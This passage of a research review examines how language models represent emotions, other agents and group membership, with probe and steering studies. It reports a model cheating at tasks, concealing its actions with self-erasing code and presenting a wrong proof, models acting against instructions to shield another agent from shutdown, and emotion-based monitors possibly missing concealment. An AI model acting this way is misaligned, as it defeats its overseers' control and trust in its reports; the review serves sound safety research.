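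Choi and Weber looked for curvature by comparing a linear map with one that measures distance through a chain of neighbouring emotions, which can flatten a bend. The second method preserved neighbours noticeably better in one dimension, but there was almost no difference in two or more. They conclude that a purely linear account is incomplete, but that linear methods still give a good approximation.

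A V shape hardly affects a linear probe for valence. Suppose misery is at (−2, 2), neutral at (0, 0) and elation at (2, 2), where the first number is valence and the second is arousal. The probe can read valence from the first number alone. The V shape might affect steering more, because a straight line from misery to elation passes through (0, 2), an intense state that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, instead of through neutral.

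The evidence for the shape is also limited. Gemma named the right emotion in only 19.4% of cases and Mistral in 13.7%, so the maps describe the comments that were easiest to classify. Choi and Weber found that the distances were spread over many dimensions, with an effective number of about 17 in Gemma. This may partly reflect their measure of distance, because most pairs in Gemma were separable with over 90% accuracy, and 20 emotions equally far apart would need 19 dimensions.

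### Emotions or situations?

The stories used to derive Claude's emotion vectors differ in situation as well as emotion. For example, desperate characters usually have fewer options left than calm ones. Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the vectors may represent such situations, which people describe in emotional words. If so, steering towards "desperate" would work by moving the model towards its representation of an agent running out of options. Using the same 100 topics for every emotion does not rule this out, because stories on the same topic can still describe different events.

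Peiris draws mainly on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its tests of that model. Activation along the "desperate" vector rose when the model kept failing at a task, then fell once the model found a way to finish, even by cheating. In one case, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors became active as the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris sees this as a response to having a way forward. An emotional reading is also possible, since people can feel satisfied with a wrong answer they believe or expect to get away with.

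Other evidence is harder to fit to a simple emotional account. In tests of destructive actions, positive emotion vectors made such actions more common and negative ones made them less common, but desperation, a negative emotion, preceded cheating. A vector for perfectionism, a personality trait, had a similar effect to the one for paranoia. Peiris suggests that both put the model in a situation that calls for caution. The emotional account could still hold, since different negative emotions also affect people differently, but Peiris objects that allowing each emotion its own effect makes the account hard to disprove.

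Peiris also cites Sofroniew and colleagues' finding that steering towards "desperate" increased cheating without making the model's writing sound desperate. This is weaker evidence, because an internal state could change a decision without changing the tone. Steering away from "calm" did make the writing visibly agitated, including outbursts in capital letters.

The proposed test uses episodes that Anthropic had already analysed, including two in which Mythos Preview concealed what it had done, for example with code that erased itself. Anthropic examined these two with sparse autoencoders, whose dictionary vectors included some for concealment and strategic manipulation, but did not report how active the emotion vectors were. Peiris proposes measuring both sets of vectors. If the concealment vectors were strongly active while the emotion vectors stayed flat, something important to the behaviour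 would lie outside the emotion space, and a monitor based on emotions would miss it. For the cheating episodes, Peiris proposes checking whether dictionary vectors for cheating become active before the "desperate" vector does.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply or the results of such a test. If the emotion vectors' activations stayed flat during concealment, that would settle the practical question about monitoring, but it would not show what the "desperate" vector represents when it is active. To find that out, researchers could write stories that place both calm and panicking characters in hopeless and easy situations. The vector's activation should track the character's feelings if it represents desperation, and the situation if it represents running out of options.

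## How models represent and treat the other party, 2025 to 2026

Most research on how models treat the other party has examined behaviour. Researchers tell a model who the other party is, then record whether the model copies that party's answers, defers to its judgement or protects it. Fewer experiments have looked for information about the other party in the model's activations.

### Following a group's wrong answers

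In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after actors had all given the same, obviously wrong answer. Participants repeated the wrong answer about 32% of the time. Soffer and colleagues ran a version of this experiment on 12 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

Each model first answered a multiple-choice question alone. If it answered correctly, it was given the question again in a new conversation, preceded by the answers of seven other participants who all chose the same wrong option. The nine tasks included science questions, logic puzzles and a text version of Asch's line-comparison task. The conformity rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model changed to the group's wrong answer.

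The average rate was 13.3% with no mention of groups. In the other conditions, the model's instructions included one sentence identifying its group, and a label beside each answer identified that participant's group.

| Grouping | Participants share the model's group | Participants belong to the other group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue or green, assigned arbitrarily | 16.4% | 4.2% | 12.2 points |
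| Own model family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% | 9.5 points |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% | 5.6 points |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% | 9.1 points |

Neither the rise for the model's own family nor the fall for humans was statistically significant compared with the 13.3% baseline. The last column is a cleaner comparison because its two conditions have identical instructions and differ only in the labels beside the answers. By this measure, the least meaningful label had the largest effect. Swapping the colours gave almost the same results, so the models were responding to whether the labels matched rather than to the colours themselves.

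People show the same pattern more strongly. Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 study in which conformity rose from 32% to 58% when participants belonged to the group, and fell to 8% when they belonged to an opposing one.

They offer two explanations for why models did not discount human participants' input as they did that of other outsiders. Training may have taught models to take human input seriously, or models may already have assumed that unlabelled participants were human, so the label added no information. Models may also expect AI assistants to do better than people on science questions. Swapping the colours rules out this kind of explanation for blue and green, but the other two groupings have no equivalent control. The outside family was always GPT, so a general distrust of GPT would produce the same result as a preference for the model's own family.

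In Asch's experiments, a single ally who gave the right answer cut conformity to about 5.5%. Among the models, an ally from the same group as the majority made almost no difference. A correct outsider made models more likely to follow their own group's mistake (21.4%, up from 16.7%), and a correct ally from the model's own group made them less likely to follow outsiders (5.2%, down from 7.6%). One possible reason is that a group boundary is much more noticeable when one label differs than when all seven are identical.

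Asking the models to reason before answering halved the baseline to 6.7%. The average rates were then 8.1% for the model's own group and 5.6% for the other group, and neither differed significantly from the new baseline. Only the colour labels still had a significant effect, and it was small. Without reasoning, labelling participants as "safety-aligned" raised conformity to 19.6%, but such credentials did not remove the preference for the model's own group.

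These were single exchanges with scripted participants, so the models had no history with them. Other researchers have let labelled agents interact repeatedly, but according to *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), none of those earlier studies separated the effect of the label from that of the history.

### Protecting another agent

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues told models about their past interactions with another AI agent, then gave them a task that could lead to that agent's shutdown. All eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted against their instructions in ways that protected the other agent, although nobody had asked them to. The rates varied widely and reached 99% in some conditions. Models protected the other agent more often when it had a record of cooperating, but they sometimes did so even when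 its record was poor.

The researchers call this "peer-preservation". In Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, they explained that they use the term only to describe behaviour and do not claim that models are conscious or have real intentions.

A replication on five of the models found the same effect of past cooperation in most scenarios, though some rates differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. To test whether the protection was specific to AI, one version replaced the AI agent with a human employee who had the same record of cooperation and would lose their job. The four models tested showed no significant difference between the human and the AI agent.

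The replication could have missed a moderate preference for AI. Its main experiments used 50 runs per condition, so the difference between two rates near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The result is still evidence against a strong loyalty to AI in particular. The models may instead object to harming anyone. Some refused the task, saying that shutting the other agent down would be unethical, and a general objection to harm would also explain why uncooperative agents received some protection.

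In the replication, the behaviour became more common with greater reasoning effort in Gemini 3 Flash but less common in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

The two lines of research point to different senses of "peer". In one, an arbitrary group label changed whose answers a model adopted, even without any shared history. In the other, past cooperation changed how often models protected another party, but whether that party was the same kind of thing as the model made no measurable difference. A single internal judgement of who counts as a peer would not easily produce both patterns. However, the experiments used different models and different tasks, so running both on one model would be a fairer test.

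### Deferring to a senior partner

*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), a master's thesis at Columbia University, examined how models behave when told they have unequal status. Two models, one of them always GPT-4.1-nano, rated the sentiment of the same film review on a scale from 0 to 1. They then received descriptions of their roles, saw each other's ratings and could revise their own. A model "deferred" if it moved towards its partner's first rating. Each condition had about 500 trials.

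| Partner of GPT-4.1-nano | Roles | GPT-4.1-nano defers | Partner defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy | Partner is junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| Another copy | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Partner is junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | No description | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Partner is senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

Two copies of one model behaved very differently, and not as equals, when one was the "senior expert and team leader" and the other the "junior trainee", even though they belonged to the same group.

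Barkett concludes that differences in capability outweigh status, because GPT-3.5-turbo deferred to the stronger model much more often than GPT-4.1-nano deferred to its own copy. But GPT-4.1-nano also deferred much more often to the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo than to its own copy (75.7% against 42.5%), which greater capability cannot explain. A simpler explanation is that two copies of a model often give a review the same first rating, which leaves nothing to defer to, and Barkett's measure counts those trials as non-deference.

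Barkett also argues that the models had some sense of their relative capability, because making the weaker model senior did not reverse the hierarchy. The results in the table do not establish this either. GPT-3.5-turbo deferred in 74% to 78% of trials whatever its role, so it may have ignored the descriptions. GPT-4.1-nano responded mainly to being senior, which roughly halved its deference in both pairings.

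In a pilot experiment, Barkett described the models' credentials and expertise without saying whose view should prevail, and the gap in deference was only 6 points and not statistically significant. In the main experiment, Barkett told the models whose judgement took precedence, and suggests that they were following an instruction more than reacting to a social cue. If so, the results show that models can act on a stated hierarchy, but not that they judge for themselves whether another party is their equal.

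### Talking to a human or an AI

None of these experiments shows how a model represents the other party. Soffer and colleagues acknowledge that a group label might give the model something like a sense of membership, or might only create a shallow association between the label and an expected answer. Researchers need to examine activations to distinguish such possibilities.

The most direct evidence comes from Metzgar's *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI*, slides from a talk about research at Princeton University. Metzgar had copies of LLaMA-2-13B-Chat talk to each other for five turns. In the instructions, Metzgar told one copy that its partner was either a human called Gregory or Rebecca or an AI called ChatGPT or GPT-4, though the partner was always another copy of LLaMA. With 50 simulated participants and 40 topics, this produced 2,000 conversations.

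In a further 2,000 control conversations, the instructions gave the model a meaningless code word, either "a human" or "an AI". The same phrases therefore appeared in both experiments, but they described the partner only in the first.

Metzgar trained a logistic regression probe at each of 41 layers to tell the two conditions apart. Each probe's input was the layer's 5,120 activation values just before the model responded. The probes were trained on 80% of the conversations and tested on the other 400.

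| | Partner's identity | Code word |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the best layer | 79.5% | 55.0% |
| Average accuracy across layers | 73.6% | 51.7% |
| Layers above chance | 41 of 41 | 0 of 41 |

With 400 test conversations, an accuracy of 79.5% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Picking the best of 41 layers also inflates the result. No layer of the code-word probes was reliably above chance, yet their best layer beat their average by about 3 points, which suggests roughly how large this inflation is. The gap between the experiments is far too large for either problem to explain, and it is almost as large when accuracy is averaged across layers.

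The control shows that the phrase "an AI" in the instructions is not enough for a probe to succeed, but the conversations themselves also differed. When the model was told its partner was human, it asked more questions and used more filler words and casual phrases such as "like". When it was told its partner was an AI, it was more polite and more positive. Of 23 measures of language and conversation quality, 17 differed with the partner's supposed identity and none with the code word. By the end of a conversation, a probe could therefore have detected the style of the text so far instead of a representation of the partner. A stricter test would keep the text of each conversation fixed and change only the description of the partner.

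Metzgar then tested whether the probe's direction affects behaviour. As the model answered 60 ordinary questions, Metzgar added four times the probe's weights to the last token's activation for "human" and subtracted the same amount for "AI", in the 15 layers with the most accurate probes. The two sets of answers differed on 13 of 21 measures of language, and 11 of those differences went the same way as in the original conversations. This agreement is better evidence than the number of differences, because Metzgar chose the steering strength partly for how many measures it changed.

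The style of the text could also explain this result. When the model was steered towards "human" and asked how to tell a neighbour to be quieter, it gave rambling advice full of stage directions such as "*giggle*". Steering the model towards casual speech might have the same effect.

Some evidence suggests that the direction contains more than style. Metzgar wrote pairs of prompts contrasting humans and AIs on ten aspects of mind, such as emotions, attention and intentions, and calculated a direction for each aspect. All ten aligned more closely with the probe's weights than the directions for two control topics did. One control contrasted the human body with its AI equivalents, for example cells that divide to repair a wound with subroutines that repair a corrupted module. Because this control also mentioned humans and AIs, those words alone do not explain the closer alignment of the ten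 aspects. Directions for formality, expertise and helpfulness did not consistently align more closely with the weights than both controls did.

### Recognising its own text

The partner-identity probe distinguishes humans from AIs in general. A model would need more specific information to recognise a copy of itself, and the other party's text is one possible source.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models react differently to text they generated themselves. They measured the entropy of a model's predictions for the next token,

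H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. Entropy is 0 if the model is certain of the next token and 0.69 if it considers two tokens equally likely.

In one experiment, five large models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model was then given all five sets of answers to read. Every model had the lowest entropy on its own answers. Since the most predictable set differed for each model, the result is not explained by one model's text being easier to predict in general. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B, which was trained only to predict text, showed no such difference, so training as an assistant seems to create it.

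The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 in models with about 70 billion. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3, it appeared after training on example answers, but only for text in the assistant's part of the conversation. Training on preferences between answers extended it to text elsewhere.

Part of the mechanism appears to be a representation of surprise, meaning how unlikely the latest token was under the model's own predictions. Steering activations towards those typical of surprising tokens raised the entropy of the next prediction, and steering them towards those typical of expected tokens lowered it. Entropy itself was also easy to decode from the activations, but steering along its representation barely changed the output.

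This signal probably would not distinguish a model's own text from text written by a copy of it. The answers in the experiment came from separate runs of the same model, and they would be just as predictable to a second copy. The signal could so help a model detect members of its own family, even if nobody labels them.

When asked, models can also report whether they wrote a text. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B to "think of a food" and explain its choice, but prefilled the start of its answer with "Haggis is". They then asked the model whether someone else had written that opening. Across five topics, it gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

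The researchers then replaced the information that later tokens receive from the user's message with the corresponding information from a different request, "Describe haggis". This reduced the probability to below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. The swap worked even when made after the answer was complete, so the model appears to compare the answer with its earlier plan only when producing the report.

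Asvin G. and Lindsey tested whether this comparison uses the representations of surprise and entropy by splitting the effect of the swap into two parts. The part within those representations did not change the model's report, while the remainder reproduced the full effect. The implicit reaction and the explicit report therefore seem to rely on different mechanisms.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) complicates this conclusion. It asked the same Llama model whether it had written various short summaries. Without steering, the model gave "me" an average probability of 0.85 for its own summaries and 0.16 for summaries by people. Strong steering along an entropy direction raised both to 0.99, and steering the opposite way lowered both to 0.05.

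Steering along an entropy direction can therefore control whether a model claims to have written a text. But strong steering made the model claim every summary or none, without making it better at telling who wrote what. The effect also came from activations outside the summary. The direction may have made the model more likely to answer "me", and may not be what the model normally uses to recognise its own writing. The question was also different, because a model cannot compare a summary from an earlier session with a plan it made in the current conversation.

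Asvin G. and Lindsey also cite a 2025 study that found a "self" vector in a smaller Llama model. Adding or subtracting the vector changed whether the model claimed to have written a text. Explicit recognition may therefore involve a single direction in some models, but the other results show that a model can react to its own text without that mechanism.

### Harm to the model and harm to the user

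Other experiments tested whether the party affected by an event can be identified from a model's activations. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) derived a direction for pain in 25 open models, using a broad definition that includes grief, humiliation and repeated failure. They took the difference in mean activations between sentences about pain and control sentences about fear, other negative emotions, bad events, bodily sensations and neutral facts, and projected out the main components of variation in the controls. Tagliabue and colleagues leave open whether models feel anything.

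They then wrote 420 short conversations. In some, the user mistreated the model, for example by insulting it or repeatedly rejecting its work. In others, the user was suffering. The rest were neutral. The researchers standardised the scores within each model, so 0 is the average conversation and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

Mistreatment of the model scored +0.43 on the pain axis, neutral conversations −0.35 and the user's suffering −0.60. Mistreatment scored higher than the user's suffering in all 25 models. The order was reversed on the fear direction, where mistreatment scored +0.16 and the user's suffering +0.38.

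The low score for the user's suffering comes largely from one of its five categories, physical pain, which scored −1.43. The other four must average about −0.39, close to the score for neutral conversations. Scores on the axis therefore rise when the model is mistreated but do not generally fall when the user suffers.

Tagliabue and colleagues checked three ways in which wording could explain the gap:

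- They built the same axis from word vectors such as word2vec. The gap between mistreatment and the user's suffering was 1.03 in the language models but between −0.44 and +0.30 in four sets of word vectors.
- Mistreatment usually involves addressing the model as "you". They therefore wrote 60 kind sentences addressed to the model, which scored −0.03 on average.
- They rewrote insults so that users aimed them at themselves, turning "You're an idiot" into "I'm an idiot". Scores fell in 22 to 24 of the 25 models, depending on the type of insult, and lost about half of their rise above neutral conversations.

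The kind sentences still scored 0.32 higher than neutral conversations, compared with 0.78 for mistreatment, so being addressed directly might account for about two fifths of the rise. Roughly half of the effect remained when the insults were self-directed. The axis therefore responds to who is being harmed, but also to hostile words and perhaps to the word "you".

Tagliabue and colleagues also point out that they read the activations just as the model was about to reply. The axis might therefore track the pain of whoever speaks next, much as Claude's emotion vectors follow the current speaker. A direct test would have the model write the user's next message after the user describes a loss. If activation along the axis rose there, the axis would represent the speaker's pain rather than the model's in particular.

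### Teams in a small model's activations

A model that is not one of the parties could also represent which of them belong together. In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) gave the 596-million-parameter model Qwen3-0.6B short texts about Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave, some of which put them in two teams. They used 200 versions of each text, shuffling the names among the roles, and recorded the activation at each name in layer 14 of 28.

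Their method doesn't look for a direction. For each pair of names, it estimates the mutual information between their activations, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The result is a 4 × 4 table, M. If D is a diagonal matrix containing the total of each row of M, the method calculates

L = I − D^(−1/2) M D^(−1/2)

and takes the eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue. Names with positive entries form one team and names with negative entries form the other.

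Suppose the mutual information is 3 between teammates and 1 between everyone else. Each row then sums to 5, and the eigenvalues of L are 0, 0.8, 1.6 and 1.6. The eigenvector for 0.8 is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), which separates the two teams. The difference between the teams' average entries is 1, the highest possible score.

Berg and colleagues repeated each experiment with five sets of texts. When the texts named two teams, the method recovered them every time, with an average score of 0.94. When everyone belonged to one team, it found the same split only once. It also worked when the texts described only who worked with whom, without mentioning teams, and it tracked the new groupings when people changed teams.

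In the most relevant test, the characters' team labels conflicted with their behaviour. The text put Alice and Bob in one team and Carol and Dave in the other, but described Alice working closely with Carol while Bob and Dave worked alone.

| Text | Score for the labelled teams | Score for the people who interact |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and interactions agree | 0.94 | 0.05* |
| Labels and interactions conflict | 0.96 | 0.03 |
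| Interactions only | 0.05 | 0.99 |

*For the split that pairs Alice with Carol, who do not work together in this version.

Explicit labels thus dominated the activations, and interactions mattered only without labels. Similarly, in the conformity experiments, a meaningless colour label had a larger effect than a real difference between models.

The signal was weak, however. In the basic experiment with two named teams, mutual information was only about 9% higher within teams than between them. Another experiment in the paper showed that shared inputs can produce a similar pattern. Berg and colleagues trained 12 small networks separately, in three groups that each learned a different rule. The method correctly found no connection between the networks when each received its own random inputs, but it found three groups when all of them received the same inputs, although the networks had never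 interacted. Names in one text always share an input, so their activations can vary together for reasons other than a representation of teams.

Word order is one such reason. A sentence such as "Team Alpha consists of Alice and Bob" places teammates side by side, and activations at neighbouring words tend to reflect the same context. Teammates stay side by side even when the names are shuffled and the order of the teams is changed. If the labels usually came before the interactions, word order could also explain why the labels had more effect than the interactions. Testing texts that keep teammates' names far apart would show how much of the result depends on team membership.

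## Should a judgement of peer-ness be linearly decodable?

No study published by December 2026 appears to have trained a probe on whether a model judges another party to be its peer. Metzgar's probe for human and AI partners comes close, and three other studies from 2026 measured something related.

In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) studied "us versus them" bias, the tendency of models to continue sentences about "we" more positively than matching sentences about "they". In four GPT-2 and Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters, they estimated how much each connection between attention heads and MLPs contributes to the bias. The most important connections for "we" and for "they" overlapped only partly, and further training changed which ones mattered. Corrupting the top connections reduced the bias more than corrupting random ones, but it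 also made the models worse at ordinary language tasks. These results don't look like a single direction from "them" to "us", although different connections could still write to the same direction. Also, "we" in these sentences refers to the speaker's group, which need not include the model.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) examined agents that gave up their own answer when their peers agreed on another. On average, the agents' activations still reflected the premise behind their original answer. They also reflected the premise behind the peers' answer, which no peer had stated. In Qwen3.5-4B, the readout of the peers' premise was 0.40, compared with 0.02 in agents that kept their own answer after one peer mentioned the wrong answer. These readouts concern the premise behind the peers' answer, not whether the agent regards them as peers, but they show that a model's agreement with a group is a poor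 guide to what its activations contain.

*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) is the closest case to equal status. It tested whether one model infers how expert its partner is during synthetic conversations about research plans. Probes decoded the partner's expertise best in early layers and hardly at all by the middle of the network. But patching the difference in expertise into early layers barely affected a readout from a late layer, while patching it in after the midpoint had more than ten times the effect. A search for peer-ness would therefore need to cover every layer with both methods. Equality also depends on the model's own level, whereas a partner's expertise, which the study calls a relational attribute, doesn't depend on the model's own knowledge.

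### Why decodability is the default expectation

A model computes its output from its activations, so if it treats peers differently from other parties, its activations must differ between the two cases. At the last layer, a weighted sum of the activation always gives the model's preference between two possible next tokens, as it did for "king" and "queen", whatever the reason for that preference. Only an experiment can show whether earlier layers contain a similar signal, or whether a probe can detect the reason for a preference as well as the preference itself.

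Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, ran such an experiment on conflicting instructions. For example, the developer's instructions (the system prompt) might require an answer in JSON, a data format, while the user asks for plain prose. The benchmark has 41 such conflicts, and a program can check whose instruction the model followed. Llama-3.1-8B followed the developer's instruction in only about 10% of cases. The researchers took the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, balanced the data between the two outcomes, and trained three kinds of linear probe to predict whose instruction it would follow.

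The best probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two outcomes) of 0.97. Balp-Straffon and colleagues consider this unsurprising, since a model that produces both outcomes must encode the distinction internally. They therefore compared the probe with a classifier that used only surface features: the type of conflict, the style of each instruction, and which side had made which demand. This baseline reached 0.80, so the activations added 17 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-OSS 20B, the best probes reached 0.95 and 0.93, or 20 and 16 points above their baselines.

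The results depended heavily on the choice of probe. In Llama, the difference of means reached only 0.81, barely above the surface features. Its direction was also nearly perpendicular to those of the two more accurate probes, with average cosine similarities of 0.02 and 0.07.

The effect of steering also depended on the direction used. In a test with four of the conflicts, Llama followed the developer in 13.2% of coherent answers without steering. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a separate logistic regression for each conflict and added the average of the four directions, which raised the figure to 53.0%. Adding the direction that best separated the outcomes raised it only to 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition.

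This is good evidence that a model's choice between two parties can be linearly decodable before it starts to answer. But the probe predicts whose instruction the model will follow, which may not depend on who the model judges to have authority. A model might obey the user because it ranks the user higher, because the user's instruction came last, or because it handles prose better than JSON. Similarly, a probe trained on whether a model adopts a colleague's answer might not detect whether the model judges that colleague to be a peer.

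The default expectation also holds only if the model's behaviour depends on the distinction. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* states this condition in its title. The paper trained small networks to play a cooperative cooking game with many different partners, and looked for models of those partners in the networks' internal states. A language model that treats peers and strangers identically may not learn to tell them apart.

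A model can encode information without encoding it linearly. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) found a signal in two large models that activation patching recovered and linear probes missed.

### "Same as me" depends on two variables

Judging that a user is "the same kind as me" requires information about both the user and the model, whereas representing the user's gender requires information only about the user, so it is doubtful that results on gender simply transfer to peer-ness. The argument below is reasoning about what a linear probe could recover, not a finding about any model.

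Suppose there are two groups. Let s be +1 if the model belongs to the first and −1 if it belongs to the second, and define o the same way for the other party. The two parties are in the same group exactly when s × o = +1.

| Model (s) | Other party (o) | Same group (s × o) |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

Imagine that activations record s and o along two directions and contain nothing else of relevance. A linear probe then computes w₁s + w₂o + b. To classify the two matching cases correctly, it needs

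w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0.

Adding these gives 2b > 0. For the other two cases, it needs

w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0,

which add up to 2b < 0. Both cannot hold, so no linear score separates the four cases.

A threshold can classify at most 75% of cases correctly if the cases are equally common. For example, s + o − 1 is positive only when both parties are in the first group, so it misses the case where both are in the second. A researcher might take 75% for a weak signal of peer-ness, but the AUC would show that there is none. The matching cases score b ± (w₁ + w₂) and the mismatched cases score b ± (w₁ − w₂). Because both pairs are centred on b, a matching case outscores a mismatched one exactly half the time, counting ties as half, which gives an AUC of 0.5. The difference between the two classes' means is also zero.

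If the activations also contain a third number equal to s × o, a probe with weights (0, 0, 1) classifies all four cases correctly.

The same contradiction arises with any number of model families for a probe that adds one score for the model's family and another for the other party's family, because swapping partners between two matched pairs leaves the pairs' combined score unchanged.

A transformer can easily compute the missing number. Since s and o are each +1 or −1,

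s × o = |s + o| − 1,

and two units of an MLP are enough to produce the absolute value. Attention could do it too, because it decides how much one token draws on another by multiplying numbers derived from each. If either part writes the result to the residual stream as a direction, "same group as me" becomes as easy to decode as gender.

Results from Soffer and colleagues give some reason to expect that a judgement of peer-ness is linearly decodable. When they swapped the colours of their arbitrary groups, conformity averaged 14.3% when the model's colour matched the other participants' and 3.2% when it did not, while the model's own colour changed the average by only 0.1 percentage points. The models' behaviour thus depended almost entirely on whether the colours matched, so they must have combined the two labels somewhere. It is an open question whether they did so in a form that a linear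 probe can find. Geiger and colleagues found a separate representation of a relation in one network but not in another.

### When the relation drops out of the data

Most experiments keep the model's identity fixed. A language model is always an AI, so s is always +1 and s × o equals o. The label "same kind as me" then coincides with "the other party is an AI", and a probe for either label is equally accurate on the other. Metzgar's probe has this ambiguity because only the partner's description varied. The same problem would arise with model families if researchers tested only a Llama model.

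An experiment by Asvin G. and Lindsey shows how the problem can arise without any labels. They gave one model conversations in the same format, with the assistant's turns written either by that model or by a small Qwen model. The activations that tracked surprise and entropy lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces in the two conditions. This difference could reflect the model's recognition of its own text or the Qwen model's style, because the experiment had only one reader and one other writer. Their comparison of entropy across five models avoids this ambiguity because each model served as both reader and writer.

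A probe for shared history could have a similar problem. If it is trained to distinguish prompts in which an agent cooperated with the model from prompts in which the agent let the model down, it might only detect that the agent is cooperative. Prompts in which the agent cooperated with someone else would test for this, serving as decoys like the neighbours in the experiments on users' gender.

Researchers can vary the model's side of the relation by assigning it to a team, as in the colour experiment. They could also run identical texts through models from different families. In a Llama model, a probe for same-family membership should score "the reviewer is a Llama model" higher than "the reviewer is a Qwen model", and in a Qwen model the order should reverse. This tests real rather than assigned membership, but each model needs its own probe, and within each model the label still depends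 only on the other party. It would be more informative to combine the designs by training a probe on assigned teams in each model and then applying it, unchanged, to model families.

### Equal status is a band

Status poses a different geometric problem. Let d be the other party's rank minus the model's, so that a senior has a positive d, a junior a negative d, and an equal a d close to zero. "Outranks me" is a threshold on d, which a linear probe can find if the activations record both ranks or the difference between them. "Is my equal" is a band in the middle:

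−t < d < t.

A single threshold on d cannot separate a middle value from the values on both sides of it. Suppose d takes only the values −1, 0 and 1. To separate 0 from the other two, a linear score wd + b must be positive at 0, so b > 0. It must also be negative at −1 and 1, and adding these two conditions gives 2b < 0, which is again a contradiction.

The failure is easy to overlook if the training data contain no juniors. A linear probe can perfectly separate equals from seniors, for example with the score 0.5 − d, which is 0.5 for an equal and −0.5 for a senior. But a junior scores 1.5, so the probe gives juniors a higher peer score than actual equals. Including all three ranks in the data would expose this.

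As with group membership, the problem could become linear if activations also record another number, in this case the size of the gap, |d|. A probe could then identify equals by a low value of |d|. The V-shaped maps of emotions have this form. The model could also have separate directions for "senior", "junior" and "equal", and a probe would then need only the "equal" direction.

Once a model has computed the separate senses of peer-ness, a linear threshold can combine them. If x is 1 for a party in the same group and y is 1 for a party of equal status, and both are otherwise 0, then x + y − 1.5 is positive only when both are 1. A broad judgement such as "a fellow agent of my own rank" could therefore be linearly decodable even though computing each part required a nonlinear step.

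### A judgement or a description?

Even a probe that detects a match between groups might detect only the prompt's description of the other party, such as "This agent is a copy of you". A judgement would be how the model regards that party, and it should be able to change while the description stays the same.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) made this distinction for preferences in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They call a representation evaluative if it reflects how favourable something is to the model in its current context, and descriptive if it reflects a property of the thing itself. In their example, representing ice cream as good is evaluative, while representing it as cold is descriptive. They asked Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to choose between pairs of tasks, converted the choices into a score for each task, and trained a linear probe to predict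 the scores from activations at the end of the task's description.

In Gemma, the predictions correlated at 0.87 with the scores of new tasks. When the researchers left a whole topic, such as mathematics or fiction, out of the training data, the correlation on that topic was still 0.83. In Qwen, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.87.

To separate evaluation from description, Gilg and colleagues used 500 harmful requests and a harmless version of each, together with answers that complied. Gemma's probe normally scored the harmful versions 4.52 points lower on average, but it scored them 1.15 points higher when a prompt told the model to play an evil character. Gilg and colleagues also trained a probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that summarises what a text is about. That probe scored the harmful versions lower in both cases, by 3.23 points normally and 1.01 points with the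 evil character prompt.

The encoder can respond to such instructions. In another test, telling the model that it must lie reversed the encoder probe's ratings of true and false statements. The result for the evil character is therefore stronger evidence of evaluation than sensitivity to prompts alone would be, but a better encoder might still reproduce it.

The direction also affected Gemma's choices. Adding it to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from those of the other moved the chance of choosing the first task to about 1% or about 99%, depending on the sign. Random directions of the same size had no effect. Steering sometimes made the model choose tasks that the character described in the prompt would reject, which is evidence against the direction representing compliance with that character.

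A comparable probe of peer-ness would use the model's behaviour as its label, such as how readily it adopts another agent's answers or protects that agent from shutdown. Researchers would then keep the description of the other agent constant and change something else that should affect the judgement. For example, the prompt could still call the agent "a copy of you" but add that someone has tampered with it. If the model stopped adopting the copy's answers and the probe's score also fell, the probe would be tracking more than the word "copy". Researchers would again need an encoder for comparison, because the added sentence changes the text.

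However, behaviour is an imperfect label. *Silent Dissent* found that agents can yield to a group while still representing the premise of their own answer. A model can also follow a colleague's answer because it is uncertain, or protect a stranger because it objects to causing harm. Using several behaviours that have little else in common would make the probe less likely to learn one of these other causes.

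### A collusion probe that barely worked

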